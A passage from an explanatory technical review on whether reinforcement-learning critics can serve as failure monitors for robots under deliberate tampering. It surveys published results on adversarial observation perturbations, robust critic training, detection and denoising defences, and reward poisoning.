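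Li and colleagues also tested how much camera images add to the information in the robot's movements. They froze their monitors and ran 1,248 attempts of equal length on two simulated tasks. Adding a measure of how unusual the images were raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain.

These audits did not include a critic, but two earlier experiments come close to comparing one with a clock. Du and colleagues' critic-based alarm usually beat retries at regular intervals. Jadhav and colleagues' frozen monitor, which resembles a critic, did better than guessing in simulations where a clock could not.

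## Does a critic-based monitor hold when the change is deliberate?

The changes discussed so far were accidents. Dust lands on a lens by chance, and much of it may do no harm. But someone who tampers with the camera feed can choose the change that does the most damage, or the one the monitor is worst at recognising. An engineer can therefore learn little about how well the monitor detects deliberate changes from its detection rate on accidental faults.

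### Small changes to the observations

Researchers usually study tampering that changes only the observations, within a small limit, and leaves the world itself unchanged. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) gives the example of a robot arm whose camera image contains noise too faint for a person to notice, while the object in view stays where it was.

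*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem mathematically. An attacker may replace each true state s with any observation in a set B(s). The controller acts on the replacement, but the next state and the reward still depend on s. The definition is also useful without an attacker, because it covers the worst case of ordinary sensor error, such as a wrong GPS position.

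Very small deliberate changes to observations can make a controller fail. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of its range lowered a standard Q-learning controller's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest.

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let V be the controller's value with correct observations and V_alt its value under the worst alterations. Then

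max [V(s) − V_alt(s)] ≤ α × D

where D is the largest change in the controller's action probabilities that an allowed alteration can cause. The limit is very loose. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while no value can exceed 100. The limit therefore says something useful only if every alteration changes the action probabilities by less than about 0.5%.

### How one image can mislead both networks

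Suppose a faint pattern in the camera image makes the networks respond as if the block were 2 cm to the right of where it is. The controller then closes the gripper 2 cm too far to the right. The critic responds as it would to an ordinary lift, because the gripper is closing where the block appears to be. The table gives invented outputs for that moment. The true chance of success is 0.05 because the pattern will stay in the image.

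| Critic | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| V | Altered image | 0.80 |
| Q | Altered image and chosen action | 0.80 |
| V | Block's real position, from a separate sensor | 0.80 |
| Q | Real position and chosen action | 0.40 |

The third row is surprising because the critic has the block's position, yet V falls only after the gripper has missed. This is because V predicts how well the controller will do if it acts as it did in training, with correct observations. Q responds at once because it scores the action that the robot is about to take, but it is still too high because its score is based on the controller having correct observations from the next step on.

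The same distinction applies to the first row. Zhang and colleagues point out that V of an altered observation is the value of the situation it shows, not the value of acting on that observation in the real situation. Making V less sensitive to small changes in the image would not remove this problem.

A separate sensor helps only if the attacker cannot alter it too. For the lifting task, it could be a second camera on its own connection or a force sensor in the gripper.

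An independently trained critic that receives the same image offers less protection. Its weights differ, so an alteration that exploits a quirk of one network may not affect the other. But both critics can still be wrong about the same image, as members of an ensemble can, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on alterations made for one network that also work on another.

### How far an ordinary critic can be trusted near its data

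In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of critic for the same fixed controllers. Both learned from temporal-difference errors. The second kind also had a robustness term, which penalised it if Q changed a lot when the action changed slightly:

λ max (Q(s,â) − Q(s,a))²

Here â is any action close to a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used each critic to find which small changes to the observations would hurt the controller most, then measured the reward under those changes. A lower reward means the critic was better at identifying harmful changes.

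| Simulated robot | Reward with correct observations | Alterations chosen with ordinary critic | Alterations chosen with robust critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |

On Hopper, alterations chosen using the ordinary critic reduced the controller's reward by 13%, although other alterations of the same size could have reduced it by 75%. The critic was therefore a poor guide to which actions were harmful, even close to familiar states. It did better on Humanoid.

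These results concern how the critic's output changes between neighbouring actions, but an alarm usually depends on the output's overall level. A critic could have an accurate level and still rank neighbouring actions badly. The researchers tried several strengths of the robustness term and kept the most effective, which gave the robust critic an advantage. The term covers only changes in the action, so it does not make the critic's output stable when the image changes.

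In *Towards Robust Policy*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison for controllers trained on fixed recordings. They warn that a poorly learned Q function will misjudge which observations are harmful. They trained their second critic with the same kind of robustness term, using up to 10,000 steps of the finished controller's behaviour in the test environment. These are the scores on a walking task, where 100 is expert performance.

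| Training method | Correct observations | Alterations chosen with original critic | Alterations chosen with new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 55.8 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 43.7 | 48.2 |

The original critic did much worse than the new one only for CQL, the method that deliberately trains a pessimistic critic. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions evidently did not make this critic a good judge of altered observations.

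### Training for robustness

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a term that is closer to what a monitor needs, because it penalises the critic when its output changes with the observation:

λ(Q(s̃,a) − Q(s,a))²

where s̃ is the altered observation. Averaged over three tasks and several kinds of alteration, the controller's score rose only from 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.87 when the observations were correct. A similar term for the controller raised it to 0.57. They did not measure whether the steadier critic was better at predicting failure.

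Other robust training methods don't constrain how high or low the critic's values are. For Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues used a term that keeps the same action valued highest when the observation changes. It worked very well in Pong, where the controller still scored 21 when its observations were altered. But if an altered image reduces the values of two actions from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.1, the controller still makes the same choice, while an alarm set to trigger below 0.4 goes off needlessly. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) adds that robustness terms make a harmful alteration less likely to succeed, but no less damaging when it does.

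A critic could instead learn the worst case directly. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier method, WocaR-RL, which trains a second, worst-case critic alongside the usual one and uses a mixture of the two to improve the controller. A low output from the second critic would be a more relevant warning than a low V, because V is estimated on the assumption that observations are correct.

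The most informative recent experiment separates what a critic learns from how the robot uses it. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, note that a value function can be accurate on correct observations without guaranteeing a good action when an observation is slightly altered. They used a five-by-five grid with a prize worth 10, a bomb worth −10 and a penalty of 1 per step. An attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the robot's real position.

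The ordinary rule takes the action with the highest value at the reported cell. The cautious rule keeps a list of all cells consistent with the reports and movements so far. It finds each action's lowest value over that list and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's worst result from tests against 21 learned attackers and with no attacker.

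| How the values were learned | Rule in use | No attacker | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary targets, data collected under attack | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary targets, data collected under attack | Cautious | −732 | −848 |
| Cautious targets, data collected under attack | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Cautious targets, data collected under attack | Cautious | −687 | −744 |

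Changing the training barely helped as long as the robot used the ordinary rule. The cautious rule gave most of the protection, but it made the robot perform much worse without an attacker, when it wandered until the 1,000-step limit in about 70% of attempts. How much performance suffers depends on how large the alterations are relative to the world. On a continuous version of the grid, where they were smaller, the cautious agent averaged 3.7 without an attacker and 1.3 against a learned one, compared with 4.1 and −18.1 for ordinary training.

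A monitor could use the same idea by reporting the lowest value over all states that might lie behind the observation:

V_low(o) = min V(s), over every s that could have produced o

If the block could be anywhere within 1 cm of its apparent position, and the values there range from 0.30 to 0.85, the monitor would report 0.30. This guards against images that make a bad situation look good, but it would also cause false alarms whenever an ordinary lift passes close to a difficult position. It still assumes that the controller sees correctly, so it does not solve the problem in the third row of the first table. For camera images, even listing the possible states would be hard. Venkatesh and colleagues worked with positions and speeds, and used exact knowledge of how the system moves. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026)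 is part of related research on guaranteed lower limits for a controller's performance.

### Detecting and repairing the observations

A monitor can also check the observations before the controller or critic uses them. The Mahalanobis detector described earlier caught most deliberate alterations in Breakout this way. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, added a repair step without changing the controller's weights.

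Their detector learns to compress and reconstruct normal sequences of observations. If any number in a new observation differs too much from its reconstruction, a second network, the denoiser, estimates the correct observation and passes that to the controller. The table shows results for controllers trained with TD3, a successor of DDPG. Each reward in the two columns for controllers under attack is the lowest across four kinds of attack.

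| Simulated robot | Defended, no attack | Undefended, under attack | Defended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,506 | 267 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d | 4,712 | 187 | 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 |
| Ant | 5,804 | −893 | 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 5,438 | 420 | 4,042 |

The defence recovered less reward with controllers trained by PPO, another standard algorithm. On Ant, for example, the lowest reward was 1,042, compared with 5,538 without an attack.

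The detector missed fewer than 4% of altered observations in nearly every test, and it classified at least 95% of normal observations correctly. A 5% error rate per step is tolerable when a false detection only replaces an observation with a similar estimate, and the defended controllers kept 91% to 100% of their normal reward. The same rate would be far too high for an alarm that stops the robot. When the attackers knew about the defence, the reward fell by up to a further 28%, although in many cases it rose.

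More recent results are less encouraging about simple detectors. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of controller, attack and defence. One defence compared each observation with recent statistics and replaced suspicious ones with the last observation it had accepted. On a scale where 1 is the reward without an attack or defence, a lunar lander trained by Q-learning scored 0.79 under one attack without the detector and −2.02 with it. In a driving task where the attacks did almost no harm, the detector reduced another controller's score from 1.00 to about 0.16. Averaging the last three observations worked better on the lander, raising the lowest undefended score from 0.59 to 0.75, but it nearly halved the same driving controller's score. The detector had no trained model of normal behaviour, so these results do not show that the 2022 method fails.

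The critic can serve as a detector too, if its temporal-difference errors are averaged over a long period. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who replaces all the sensor feedback with output from an imperfect model of the system. For each state and action, their monitor averages

Q(s,a) − r − γV(s′)

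Let ε be the largest error in the critic's values. Without an attack, the size of this average eventually stays below (1 + γ)ε, so the alarm threshold goes there. Let Φ be the smallest amount, over all states and actions, by which the attacker's model misstates the expected reward plus the discounted next value. The monitor is guaranteed to detect the attack without false alarms, given enough data, if

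Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Suppose a grip really holds half the time, but the false feedback shows it holding 80% of the time. If holding is worth 0.80, slipping is worth 0.10 and γ is 0.99, the misstatement is 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21. If every other misstatement is at least as large, a critic with a maximum error of 0.05 is accurate enough, because the misstatements all exceed the limit of 0.199. With a maximum error of 0.10, the limit rises to 0.398 and the guarantee no longer applies.

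This is the best theoretical case for using a frozen critic to detect tampering, but its conditions are demanding. The system must have finitely many states, and the engineer must know a limit on the critic's error for all of them. False feedback that replaces one outcome with another of equal value leaves the average unchanged, however different the two outcomes are. The method also needs the same state and action to recur many times, so it suits a factory process that runs for months better than a single lift.

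### Corrupting a critic that keeps learning

A critic that keeps learning can also learn from false observations or outcomes, a risk that freezing its weights avoids.

Suppose a worn grip succeeds 30% of the time, and the alarm sounds when the critic's value falls below 0.35. If someone replaces a random tenth of the outcomes with successes, the critic learns a value of 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.37, and the alarm stops. If the worn grip instead accounts for a tenth of all attempts and all the false records are of that grip, the critic learns a value of 1. The overall share of false records is the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot judge the damage from that share alone. The anchor in Jadhav and colleagues' monitor, which ties the monitor's weights to their original values, would limit the effect of a few false outcomes but not of hundreds.

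Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, studied how well Q-learning can resist false rewards. At each step, with probability ε (which must be below one half), the program receives an arbitrary number instead of the true reward. Their method stores the rewards for each state and action and uses a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. For example, the rewards 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 50 have an ordinary mean of 10.64, but dropping the highest and lowest gives 0.83. The method also rejects estimates outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate.

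They proved that after T steps the error in the Q-values is roughly proportional to

1/√T + √ε

More data removes the first term but not the second. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε in general, so halving that error requires reducing the share of false rewards, ε, to a quarter of its current value. This result allows for true rewards that are occasionally very large, which makes false ones harder to recognise. Outcomes limited to 0 and 1 are easier, since replacing a random share ε of them shifts their average by at most ε. But the analysis assumes that each reward has the same chance of being false, which rules out an attacker who concentrates on one grip. It also covers tables of values, not neural networks. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies linear problems and finds that some are naturally resistant to false rewards.

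Altered observations can corrupt learning as well. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper with altered observations in half of the steps, the controller's reward with correct observations fell from 3,168 to 174. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disturbances add up over an attempt, so strong ones can make the task unsolvable and leave the controller with nothing useful to learn from. Venkatesh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by computing each update from the true state, which is available in a simulator but not to a robot in use.

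Fixed weights do not always prevent this kind of corruption, because some networks adapt by taking recent actions and rewards as input. False rewards can then change their behaviour without changing their weights. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained such a network alongside simulated attackers that falsified its rewards. On simple problems with repeated choices, it did much better against a learned attacker than standard algorithms did, including some designed to tolerate false rewards. A frozen critic that receives recent rewards as input would need similar protection.
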